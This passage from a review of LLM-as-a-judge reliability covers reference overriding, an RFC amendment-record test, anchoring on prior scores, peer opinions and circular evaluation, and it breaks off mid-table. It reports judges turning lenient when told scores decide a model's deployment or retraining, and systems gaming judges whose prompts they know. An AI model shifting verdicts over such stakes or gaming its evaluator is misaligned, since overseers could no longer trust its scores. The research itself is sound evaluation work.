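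Lee and colleagues reply that absurd references were necessary to create clear conflicts, and that a judge in this kind of grading should assess answers against the reference it receives, even when the reference conflicts with its own knowledge. This is convincing when the instructions are explicit. GPT-4o continued to override references after the prompt had forbidden it, so ambiguous instructions cannot fully explain the behavior. When a judge overrides the reference without saying so, a developer who sees a low score also cannot tell whether the system contradicted the reference or the judge did.

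Suppose nevertheless that the aim is truth about the world. Let e be the share of references that are wrong, d the share of those that the judge detects, and f the share of sound references that it wrongly overrides. Overriding improves the grades only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

If 5% of references are wrong and the judge detects 80% of those, it can override at most 4.2% of the correct references before it introduces more errors than it fixes. A strong judge might stay under that limit on familiar trivia. It is less likely to on recent events or a company's internal records, where its knowledge is outdated or missing, and these are common reasons for supplying context.

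The judge can grade by the reference and report separately that the reference looks wrong. It would then pass "Bing Russell" and note that the reference probably contains an error, and a person could correct the reference and grade the answers again.

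## Experiments in which the context is incomplete or misleading

A judge can also trust supplied text too much, following a note or a score even when the same prompt contains better evidence. For example, an assistant may accurately quote a regulation that a newer one has replaced. Checking the quotation would not reveal the problem, so the developer may also give the judge a record of which document replaced which. Such records often have gaps, and a judge that relies on the record alone will pass outdated citations whose replacements are missing from it.

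### The document-currency test

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four judges on this problem in November 2026. They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards and related guidance. They drew 48 cases in which one RFC replaced another from the publisher's index. The test needs no human labels because the index records each replacement and its date.

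One of them concerns RFC 6312, a guide to the IPv6 internet protocol in mobile networks from July 2011. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. The judge sees a question asking which document specifies that title on a given date, together with an answer that cites one document. Each replacement comes with four such answers:

| Answer | Document cited | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
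| Fault | The old document, after its replacement | Flag as replaced |
| Control | The new document, on the same date | Pass |
| Date control | The old document, before the new one existed | Pass |
| Decoy | An older document from another pair, which a newer one updated but did not replace | Pass |

The date control detects judges that object to old documents whatever the date. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls. The decoy detects judges that object to any document with a newer one beside it.

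The judge always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues deleted any sentence in the abstracts that said one document had replaced the other, so the judge had to infer this. In most conditions, the prompt also included one line from the record giving the cited document's status on the date in question. The team then removed a random half of the links from the record, which left 24 replaced documents listed as "in force". They call these errors gap faults.

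A judge got credit for finding a fault only if it said the document had been replaced. This rule kept irrelevant complaints from distorting the results. For instance, when given both texts but no record, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but none of its objections was that the document was out of date.

The baseline is a lookup in the record, with no language model. It catches every fault when the record is complete, but none of the gap faults when the record is incomplete. Any gap fault that a judge catches is therefore an improvement on the lookup alone.

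### What the judges missed

With the complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The lookup did equally well, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability. The table shows how many of the 24 gap faults each judge caught from the texts alone and with the damaged record presented in each of four ways.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
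|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the line read "in force", every judge lost catches and none gained any. Claude lost the fewest, with eight. If the record had no effect, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.8%. The team also removed a second random half of the links, which added 12 new gap faults. The drop recurred for all four judges. Over the 36 different links, the drop was 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude.

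An omission from the record was enough to mislead the judges. The wording "no replacement recorded" is true even where the record has a gap, but with it the judges still missed most of the errors they had stopped catching.

The judges made no comment on nearly all the faults they missed, possibly because the list of permitted reasons had no entry for a conflict between the record and the texts. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 gap faults, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts, although it still did not name any document as replaced. The reply format does not explain why the other judges failed to comment.

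### What the warnings restored

The models recovered some of their lost catches when the line appeared under a heading that labeled it an unverified note from an automated tagger. They also did so when the prompt included a warning that the record omitted some replacements. Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of their lost catches. Claude recovered seven of its eight, too few to be statistically significant after correction for the team's 12 comparisons. Gemma recovered at most five of 13.

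False alarms also returned with the warning. When the line was presented as authoritative, GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly flagged none of the 48 decoys. With the warning, they flagged eight and six respectively, the same numbers as when they had only the texts. Claude's false alarms rose from four to seven, and Gemma's from none to one.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges had gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two sources. They argue that the record was correct about every decoy, so a judge that weighed the evidence would have had no reason to flag more of them. But the judge could not distinguish correct "in force" entries from incorrect ones. Once some replacements are known to be missing, every "in force" entry is weaker evidence, so even an ideal judge might raise more false alarms.

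The full results also suggest that the judges still used the record. With the warning, each of the four judges caught all 24 faults that the record still listed. From the texts alone, each had caught between 18 and 23. If a record's only errors are omissions, it is right to trust "replaced" and doubt "in force". The next table adds up missed faults and false alarms about currency over all 192 answers.

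| Judge | Texts alone | Complete record | Damaged record | Damaged record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 4 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 1 | 25 | 20 |
| Lookup | n/a | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Every judge made fewer errors when given the damaged record with a warning than when given the texts alone or the damaged record without a warning. Some differences are tiny, such as 10 against 11 for GPT-5.5.

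### Was it wrong to follow the record?

The prompt presented the line as an official lookup and gave no hint of gaps, so trusting it was a defensible choice. Whether it pays depends on how complete the record is. If a share g of the links is missing, a judge that simply follows the record misses 48g of the 48 faults and makes no other errors. Gemini and GPT-5.5 each made 11 errors from the texts alone, so for them the two approaches break even at

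g = 11 / 48 ≈ 23%

For Claude and Gemma, which made 23 errors each, the figure is 48%. With fewer gaps than that, following the record would have produced fewer errors on this set of answers. Following the record would have a larger advantage in a collection with more documents like the decoys, because reading the texts would cause more false alarms.

The texts gave only indirect evidence of replacement. In this corpus, a new RFC usually repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, and the judges seem to have treated that resemblance as a sign that one had replaced the other. They did worse on the 15 pairs with different titles, where GPT-5.5 caught 13 faults from the texts, Gemini 11, Claude seven and Gemma two. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. A contract amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes, so judges might catch far fewer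 outdated citations in a collection of contracts.

The test covers one corpus and one kind of error, citing a document that another has entirely replaced. The judges saw abstracts instead of full documents, and the team removed links at random, whereas real records may tend to miss recent changes or particular issuers. The numbers are too small to rank the judges. In the pilot, which had a different set of gaps, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 errors it had caught from the texts. Some decoys are debatable. For example, all four judges flagged RFC 6810. A newer document had updated it with a new version of the same protocol, which a reader might well prefer.

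Shah and colleagues first tried the test on Indian rooftop-solar regulations, but the answer key failed their quality checks. Human reviewers disagreed with it on 18 of 60 candidate cases. The study therefore has no second corpus to confirm the result.

### Earlier scores

Some systems also show the judge the score that an earlier draft received. Unlike an amendment record, which is relevant to whether a citation is current, that score should not decide the new draft's grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such scores on eight judges. The judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one version of the prompt, a few lines of metadata described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a "prior score", which the team had drawn at random from below 4.

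Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings with the metadata than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's average fell by only 0.03 points, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

The value of the prior score did not always matter. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full metadata. A prior score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summarization task, however, higher prior scores led to higher new ones. The attempt number always appeared with the prior score, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop the prior score alone caused.

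The same team tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had sorted the items into three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly without the classifier's label and 11.3% with it. For the other 219 items, the team supplied a wrong label chosen at random, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 verdicts that were right without the supplied label, 17 changed to match it.

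The label was wrong in all these cases, so the experiment measures the harm from following it but not the possible benefit. GPT-4.1 alone was right on 215 of the 441 items, and the older classifier on 219. A genuine earlier label could have been as good as the judge's own verdict, and a judge that gave it some weight might have done better overall.

An instruction to disregard the metadata had mixed effects. With the instruction, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the compliance data was 74.4% whether or not there was a wrong label, so the average loss disappeared. On the summarization task, the metadata lowered the score by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. Shah and colleagues note that their warning named a specific defect in the record, and that their prompt contained the contrary evidence. Either difference might explain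 why their warning worked better.

### Other agents' opinions

In a multi-agent system, several models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer, and the judge may see the discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer with and without the opinions of six named peers. The peers all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly.

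The team estimated a number γ for each judge. It is positive if the judge's ratings rise when the peers are all correct and fall when they are all wrong, and negative if the reverse happens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the estimates were:

| Judge | γ |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 |
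| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 |

Since γ is on the log-odds scale, seeing six correct peers multiplied Mistral's odds of giving a higher rating by e^0.64, or about 1.9, and cut Gemma's odds by about 28%. The estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini come from separate calculations on less data, so their sizes are not directly comparable with the others. A developer who averaged several judges might see no effect, because the shifts would partly cancel out.

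These shifts are not necessarily errors, because the estimate doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the peers. If an agent kept its correct answer while all six peers were wrong, a lower rating would mean that the judge had followed the peers. But if the agent had adopted their mistake, a lower rating could mean that the peers' comments helped the judge spot it. The experiment shows that the opinions changed the ratings, but not how often they made them less accurate.

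Hiding all extra material does not solve the problem, because judges can then underrate correct answers. Guerra and colleagues also had the four small open-weight judges rate answers known to be correct. The judges gave 73.3% of these answers a 4 or 5 without a reference answer and 97.5% with one.

### What the verdict will be used for

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) added a short statement to the prompts of three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and left the 1,520 responses unchanged. The statement, which had no bearing on whether a response was safe, warned that low scores would lead to the model's retraining or permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

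In the largest reported shift, DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected this statement to make judges stricter.

The overall effect is less certain than the paper suggests. On two safety benchmarks, it reports average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and statement, but averaging its detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The paper also counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change, while the detailed results contain 46 shifts towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 comparisons with no change. Each neutral result is the baseline for three comparisons, so an unusually strict neutral run would make all three look lenient. The evidence supports a small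 average shift that varies considerably between datasets.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that inspecting the reasoning would not reveal the bias. They may be right, but the search itself could have failed, because its terms included "production" and "consequence", which one would expect to appear by chance in thousands of explanations about harmful requests.

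### Claims that go beyond the cited passage

A cited passage can be genuine and relevant but still support less than the response claims. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 198 pairs of claims to test whether judges notice this. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, which supports only the weaker one. One passage says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim says that they were. Another gives the average number of people infected by one Ebola patient as around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gives it as exactly 2.0.

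Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1) scored every claim separately. When prompted to judge only whether the passage supported the claim, they failed to score the supported claim higher in 47.2% of cases. When prompted to judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the claim's wording, they failed in 24.5%. The failure rate was 50.9% with a prompt containing irrelevant criteria, so extra instructions alone did not cause the improvement.

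Under the generic prompt, the judges were best at detecting claims that turned an association into a cause. They were worse at detecting omitted hedges, outdated information and false numerical precision.

These failure rates include ties, in which both claims got the same score. Under the stricter prompt, each claim scored either 1 or 0, so a correct ordering always gave a margin of 1. The judges ordered 75.5% of cases correctly and the average margin was 0.754, so a judge preferred the exaggerated claim in at most about one of the 792 cases. Nearly all the other failures were ties or cases in which the judge gave no usable reply. The failure rate does not distinguish judges that accepted both claims, including the unsupported one, from judges that were too strict and rejected both.

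The ties also explain why a simple count of shared words failed on only 32.8% of pairs, fewer than the judges did under the generic prompt. Word counts produce finely graded scores that seldom tie, so their lower failure rate does not mean they recognize evidence better. The 47.2% figure does not estimate how often judges accept exaggerated claims in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues chose passages with clear limits.

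### Why judges trust some material too much and other material too little

The judges in *Judging Against the Reference* often overrode a false reference they were told to follow, whereas the judges in the document-currency test followed a record they should have questioned. Differences between models cannot fully explain this contrast, because GPT-4.1 made both kinds of mistake. It often overrode randomly swapped references, but it corrected only about half as many compliance labels when it could see the earlier wrong label as when it could not.

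A simple sum shows how both can happen. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a document is still in force, suppose that the judge's verdict depends on

b + t + w × s

Here b is the judge's belief from training, t is the evidence in the other texts, s is what the supplied material states, and w is the weight the judge gives to that material. Each term is positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". This is only a way to organize the results, and none of the studies fitted such a model.

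A judge resists "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's enemy because b weighs strongly against that answer, but the judge probably has no comparable belief about the status of RFC 6312. The record entry is plausible, the prompt presents it as an official lookup, and t rests only on the resemblance between two abstracts, so even a moderate w can decide the verdict.

The correct weight also differs between kinds of context. When the instructions define the reference as correct, w × s should outweigh everything else. An amendment record should be weighted by how complete it is, and a score drawn at random should get no weight. A judge that gave everything the same fairly high w would trust the reference too little and the random score too much.

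Researchers have tested only parts of this explanation:

| Proposed factor | What researchers tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Plausible swapped references generally caused smaller losses of accuracy than random ones | Absurd entries in an amendment record |
| Conflict with a firm belief | The loss nearly vanished when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer | What the judges already knew about the RFCs |
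| Stated authority | Labelling the record as unverified restored most or all of the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5 | The same label on a reference answer |
| Form of the material | Rewording the record entry restored few catches | The same statement presented as a reference, a record entry or an opinion |

The evidence on authority is less direct for peer opinions. Guerra and colleagues gave one peer a title such as "team leader" in half the trials. When all the peers were wrong, the title made answering agents more likely to adopt the false claim, but the results for judges combine trials with and without a title.

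The prominence of the record entry is another possible cause. The entry was short, explicit and placed just before the judge's instructions, and Shah and colleagues did not vary its length or position. The unverified label and the warning did not make the entry less prominent, yet three of the four judges again caught most of the faults that they could catch from the texts, so prominence alone does not explain the results for those three.

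Newer judges may also defer more to supplied text in general. GPT-5 followed nearly all the swapped references, and GPT-5.5 followed the damaged record on most of the gap faults. To separate this explanation from the others, researchers would have to give one judge the same false statement in several forms. For example, the claim that the Star Wars novel came out in 1978 could appear as a reference answer, a library record or another agent's opinion, each with and without a label marking it as unverified.

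## Comparisons with human raters and checks in working systems

Experiments with altered context show how judges handle errors that researchers planted. Researchers test judges on ordinary outputs by having people grade the same responses and measuring how often the human and LLM grades agree. In contextual evaluation, the human raters must also read the context, and a hurried rater can miss the one sentence that determines the correct verdict.

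Suppose that a rater gives the right yes-or-no verdict with probability h and a judge with probability j, and that their errors are independent. They agree with probability

a = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)

If two human raters choose between two verdicts, are each right 90% of the time, and make errors independently, they will agree with each other 82% of the time. A perfect judge will agree with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that is more accurate than people can therefore agree with them more often than they agree with one another. Shared errors also raise agreement. If a rater and a judge both recognise a claim as true and neither checks it against a passage that doesn't support it, they will agree on the wrong verdict. High agreement is evidence that a judge could replace similar raters on similar responses, but it does not prove that either is right.

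### People also misread passages

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human raters on answers that 45 systems gave to 36 questions at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. For each sentence in an answer, the human raters and GPT-4o judged whether the first passage cited supported it fully, partly or not at all.

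On 22 of the questions, the raters labelled 6,742 sentences without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o and the raters gave the same label 56% of the time. The published label counts imply chance agreement of about 34%, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support for 18% of the sentences, compared with 35% for the raters.

Some of the disagreement came from human mistakes. Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements from the whole study and had another person relabel them. Among those from the 22 questions, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original rater 31% and with neither 18%. If the new labels and the labels on which GPT-4o and the raters had agreed were all correct, GPT-4o would have been right on about 78% of all sentences and the raters on about 70%. Both figures rest on one person's judgment, and they are probably too high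 because nobody rechecked the agreements.

The human raters sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 as unsupported, although the passage gave both ages. Another accepted a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles that the cited passage did not support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that raters occasionally relied on memory, much as LLM judges did when they overrode swapped references. GPT-4o also made errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing or missing a claim at the end of a sentence.

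On the other 14 questions, the raters saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, or a kappa of about 0.57. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was more accurate on those questions, because the raters may have deferred to it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the rubber-stamp effect and suggests planting wrong labels to check whether raters are paying attention. Many of the raters' corrections may also have been mistakes. When raters overruled GPT-4o, the person who rechecked their work agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the raters 37% of the time.

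Agreement was much better on the ranking of whole systems. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two rankings order pairs of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

GPT-4o's scores and the human scores had a tau above 0.79, so they ordered at most roughly 10% of pairs of systems differently. Errors on single sentences partly cancel out over a system's many answers, and leniency towards every system does not change the ranking. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking systems but unreliable for checking whether a particular citation is sound.

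### Grading against a supplied answer

*Judge's Verdict*, which NVIDIA researchers posted in October 2025, reports much higher agreement on a different task. Three expert annotators each compared 1,994 answers, mostly from RAG systems, with reference answers and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 LLM judges did the same. Each judge scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

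A judge first had to reach a Pearson correlation (r) of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 did. The team then measured each judge's kappa with each annotator and compared the average with the agreement between annotators, a kappa of 0.801:

z = (κ of the judge − mean κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

The team called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. The table shows seven of the 36 that passed the correlation test.

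| Judge | r | Kappa | z | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.860 | 0.786 | 0.18 | Human-like |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.823 | 0.754 | −1.31 | Neither |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 | Neither |

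The kappa test was meant to identify judges that had a high correlation despite a constant error. All the judges that passed the correlation test had kappas from 0.709 to 0.813, so the kappa test made the standard stricter but did not identify any judges with this problem.

The z-scores are hard to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B has a positive z although its kappa is below the human average, and Llama-3.1-8B has a much worse z than GPT-4o despite a slightly higher kappa. The formula cannot produce these results, because it uses the same human mean and standard deviation for every judge. The paper says the human average varies with the judge in the group but does not explain how. The kappas are clearer. Five judges matched or exceeded the human figure of 0.801, and all 27 in the two approved categories came within 0.05 of it.

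The paper raises the possibility that super-consistent judges are more reliable than people, or that they miss nuances on which people reasonably differ. The margin, 0.813 against 0.801 for the top judge, is too small to give much support to either explanation. That judge, Mixtral-8x22B, was also one of the four models that wrote the answers. The paper does not break down the results by which model wrote the answer, so it is unclear whether this raised the judge's score.

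The reference answer already contained the relevant evidence, so the judges in this study did not have to find it in the retrieved documents. The study also did not replace correct references with false ones, so it could not detect judges that grade from memory instead of using the reference. It classifies Llama-3.3-70B as human-like, although the model often failed to follow the reference in Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference test.

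### Showing the judge human annotations

Faithfulness is harder to judge without a reference answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested specialised detectors and general-purpose models on four sets of summaries that people had checked for unsupported claims. They measured balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 81.6% on AggreFact, 82.6% on RAGTruth and 76.3% on TofuEval, but only 65.9% on FaithBench. The best result on FaithBench was 68.8%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. FaithBench contains summaries by ten models of each of 75 articles, which were chosen from those on which existing detectors often disagreed. The low scores therefore show that detectors struggle with hard cases, but do not measure how often they err on typical summaries.

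Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article along with human annotations. The annotations mark each unsupported passage, point to the relevant part of the article and classify the problem. The table compares FaithJudge with the earlier prompt on FaithBench, in percent.

| Judge | Without annotations | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
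| o3-mini | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

All models except Llama-3.1-8B improved substantially. On RAGTruth, o3-mini gained less, with 4.6 points for summaries and 3.8 for question answering, where it had started above 80%. It gained 10 points on a task that turned structured business data into text.

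Even with annotations, o3-mini missed 74 of the 396 summaries with clearly unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones. These counts exclude 84 summaries that annotators labelled "benign" because they added something supported by general knowledge but absent from the article. These additions are unfaithful under the strict definition, but o3-mini passed 50 of the 84 summaries. Annotators often disagreed about benign cases too, so not all 50 are clear mistakes. Balanced accuracy with annotations was 77.6% when benign and questionable summaries counted as unfaithful.

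The method needs annotations for each new source because much of the information it gives the judge is specific to one article. If two models misstate the same date, the judge can use the annotation of one error to find the other. Tamber and colleagues do not report a test with annotated summaries of different articles, so it is unknown how useful those would be as examples. FaithJudge suits a developer who will test many models on a fixed test set. In a customer-support system that retrieves different documents for every question, people would need to annotate several responses to each new set of documents before the judge could use them as examples.

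FaithJudge ranked the ten models that wrote the FaithBench summaries and ordered six of the 45 possible pairs differently from the human annotations (Kendall's tau of about 0.73). An older leaderboard based on a specialised detector differed on 16 pairs (tau of about 0.29). The comparison somewhat favours FaithJudge because the older leaderboard also used other articles.

### When the system uses the judge's methods

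Agreement with people can also fall after a judge becomes popular, because developers build similar models into the systems that it grades. Let the judge's score for a passage be

J = Q + E

where Q is the passage's real relevance and E is the judge's error. A search system that puts the passages with the highest J first will usually find more relevant passages, but it also favours those that the judge overrates. If the same judge then evaluates the system, its errors count as successes.

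Dietz and colleagues simulated this circularity with the 60 best retrieval systems from the 2024 RAG track. They used UMBRELA, an LLM judge of relevance, to reorder each system's results, then evaluated the new order with both UMBRELA and human labels. The reordering improved results by the human labels. But tau between the system rankings by UMBRELA and by human labels fell from 0.84 to 0.63, so the share of system pairs ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

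The simulation is an extreme case in which one judge fills both roles, and it concerns retrieved passages rather than written answers. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger for written reports. A system with access to the judge's prompts or list of expected facts could get near-perfect scores.

Using a different model as the judge may not prevent circularity, because the two models can still share a method, such as checking an answer against a generated list of facts. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes circularity from self-preference, in which a judge favours text that resembles its own. It provides data and software for testing judges on new RAG systems before the human labels become public, so the judges cannot have learned those labels in training.

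In their first experiments, Farzi and colleagues compared the official rankings from three TREC 2025 tracks with those from two LLM judges and a simple scorer based on word matching and response length. In DRAGUN, systems have to help readers assess the credibility of a news article, while in RAG and RAGTIME they have to write long answers with citations. The table gives tau, and the measure for RAGTIME is coverage of expected facts.

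| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching and length | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 |

On DRAGUN and RAG, the LLM judges reversed the official order of roughly 25% to 30% of system pairs. On DRAGUN, they did worse than the simple scorer.

An automatic judge running on Llama 3.3 70B produced RAGTIME's official scores, so the better figures on that track partly measure whether one LLM judge agrees with another and should not count as comparisons with people. RAGTIME is also the only track on which the Llama judge beat Qwen, which Farzi and colleagues attribute to the shared model family. The evidence for that explanation is thin, because the Llama judge's lead in tau is only 0.018 and Qwen has the higher Pearson correlation with the same official scores (0.953 against 0.935).

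### Small checks in the field

In a few smaller studies, people who knew a system well read a judge's verdicts on it. The samples are too small to give general error rates, but the studies reveal problems that a benchmark might not.

*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a technical-support assistant at the Romanian agency that finances rural investment. The agency's data cannot leave the building, so the judge was a 744-billion-parameter model running slowly on a local machine. The judge compared the assistant's answers with how staff had resolved each support ticket.

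Under the first grading instructions, the judge reported a hallucination rate of 60%. A person read 20 verdicts and found that the judge was penalising the assistant for proposing a fix instead of carrying it out, even though the assistant was not allowed to carry out fixes. After Mușetoiu corrected the instructions, a human audit of 21 new verdicts found about 76% of them sound. With so few verdicts, the 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 89%. In one of the unsound verdicts, the judge rejected an answer that matched the real resolution almost word for word.

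A wider audit covered 45 of the 151 verdicts, concentrating on very high and very low scores. The auditors overturned at least three of the five verdicts in which the judge had scored an answer as completely disagreeing with the real resolution. The judge's grades also did not rise when the assistant's answers appeared to improve. After a change to how the assistant assembled its context, its answers to 27 tickets contained 83% of the key database names from the real resolutions, up from 46%, but the judge's average grade fell from 4.63 to 4.41 out of 5, a drop within random variation. Mușetoiu uses the judge's averages to decide where to look for problems and requires a person to confirm any individual verdict before acting on it.

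Specialised texts are also difficult to judge because experts disagree about the right grade. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges mark essays on 81 German public-law exam cases against reference solutions averaging 7,080 words. The judges gave 100 points to the reference solutions and 0 to solutions for the wrong case. This shows that they can recognise the extremes, but it doesn't test how well they grade real essays, which fall between them.

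Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which the harshest and most generous human marks for the same law-exam answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. They also cite BenGER, another German law benchmark, whose LLM judge had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with human markers. That kappa may be respectable when people differ so much, but we can't tell from the 6.47-point range, because it depends on how many people marked each answer and can't be converted into a kappa between two markers.

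### A comparison that depended on the judge

A small pilot from November 2026 shows how the choice of judge can change a product decision. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 cases, and each model answered every case five times. Each case had a three-part question and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. A good response answers the covered parts from the material and makes no claim about the rest.

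Two judges then scored the same responses. The table shows the share of parts each model handled correctly when it was not explicitly told to stay within the material.

| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | +0.10 (+0.01 to +0.19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 (−0.11 to +0.08) |

A developer using Haiku as the judge would choose Haiku over Llama, but the two models were indistinguishable when Sonnet was the judge. Sonnet found unsupported claims added to otherwise correct answers at a rate of 56% for Haiku's answers and 41% for Llama's, compared with 25% and 26% under the Haiku judge. The larger increase for Haiku's answers is consistent with self-preference, but Haiku may also have written more of the subtle additions that a lenient judge misses. The difference between the models under the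 Haiku judge was also uncertain, since its interval only just excluded zero.

Mohammadi checked the judges by labelling small samples without seeing their verdicts. In the first check, he and the Haiku judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89). He then added a category for correct answers with an unsupported claim attached, and agreement fell to 18 of 30 (kappa 0.45). In a later round with clearer rules, agreement was 20 of 30 for Haiku (kappa 0.52) and 22 of 30 for Sonnet (kappa 0.61). Agreement fell because the new category made the task harder. The judge now had to notice small exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no", and Mohammadi found on rereading that he had made errors too. The later round used responses from models that had been told to stay within the material, so it does not show which judge was right in the table.

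He also ran the faithfulness score of Es and colleagues on 20 responses. It gave none of them full marks, including five he considered free of unsupported claims, because it treated statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A team that relied on this score would penalise its system for correctly declining to answer.

A model's ranking can stay similar when the judge changes, even if its score does not. Tamber and colleagues had three judges check the same 511 responses by o3-mini, and the judges flagged 29, 64 and 94 of them as unfaithful. All three still ranked o3-mini first or second among the three models compared. The choice of judge matters more when the systems being compared are closer in performance.

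### Why some results look better than the benchmarks

Results from comparisons with human raters range from encouraging to poor, even for one model. The next table shows five results for GPT-4o as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the rough scale used earlier to compare MiniCheck with o1. Kappa is already on this scale. Human errors lower the results for citation support in particular.

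| Task | Result | Chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
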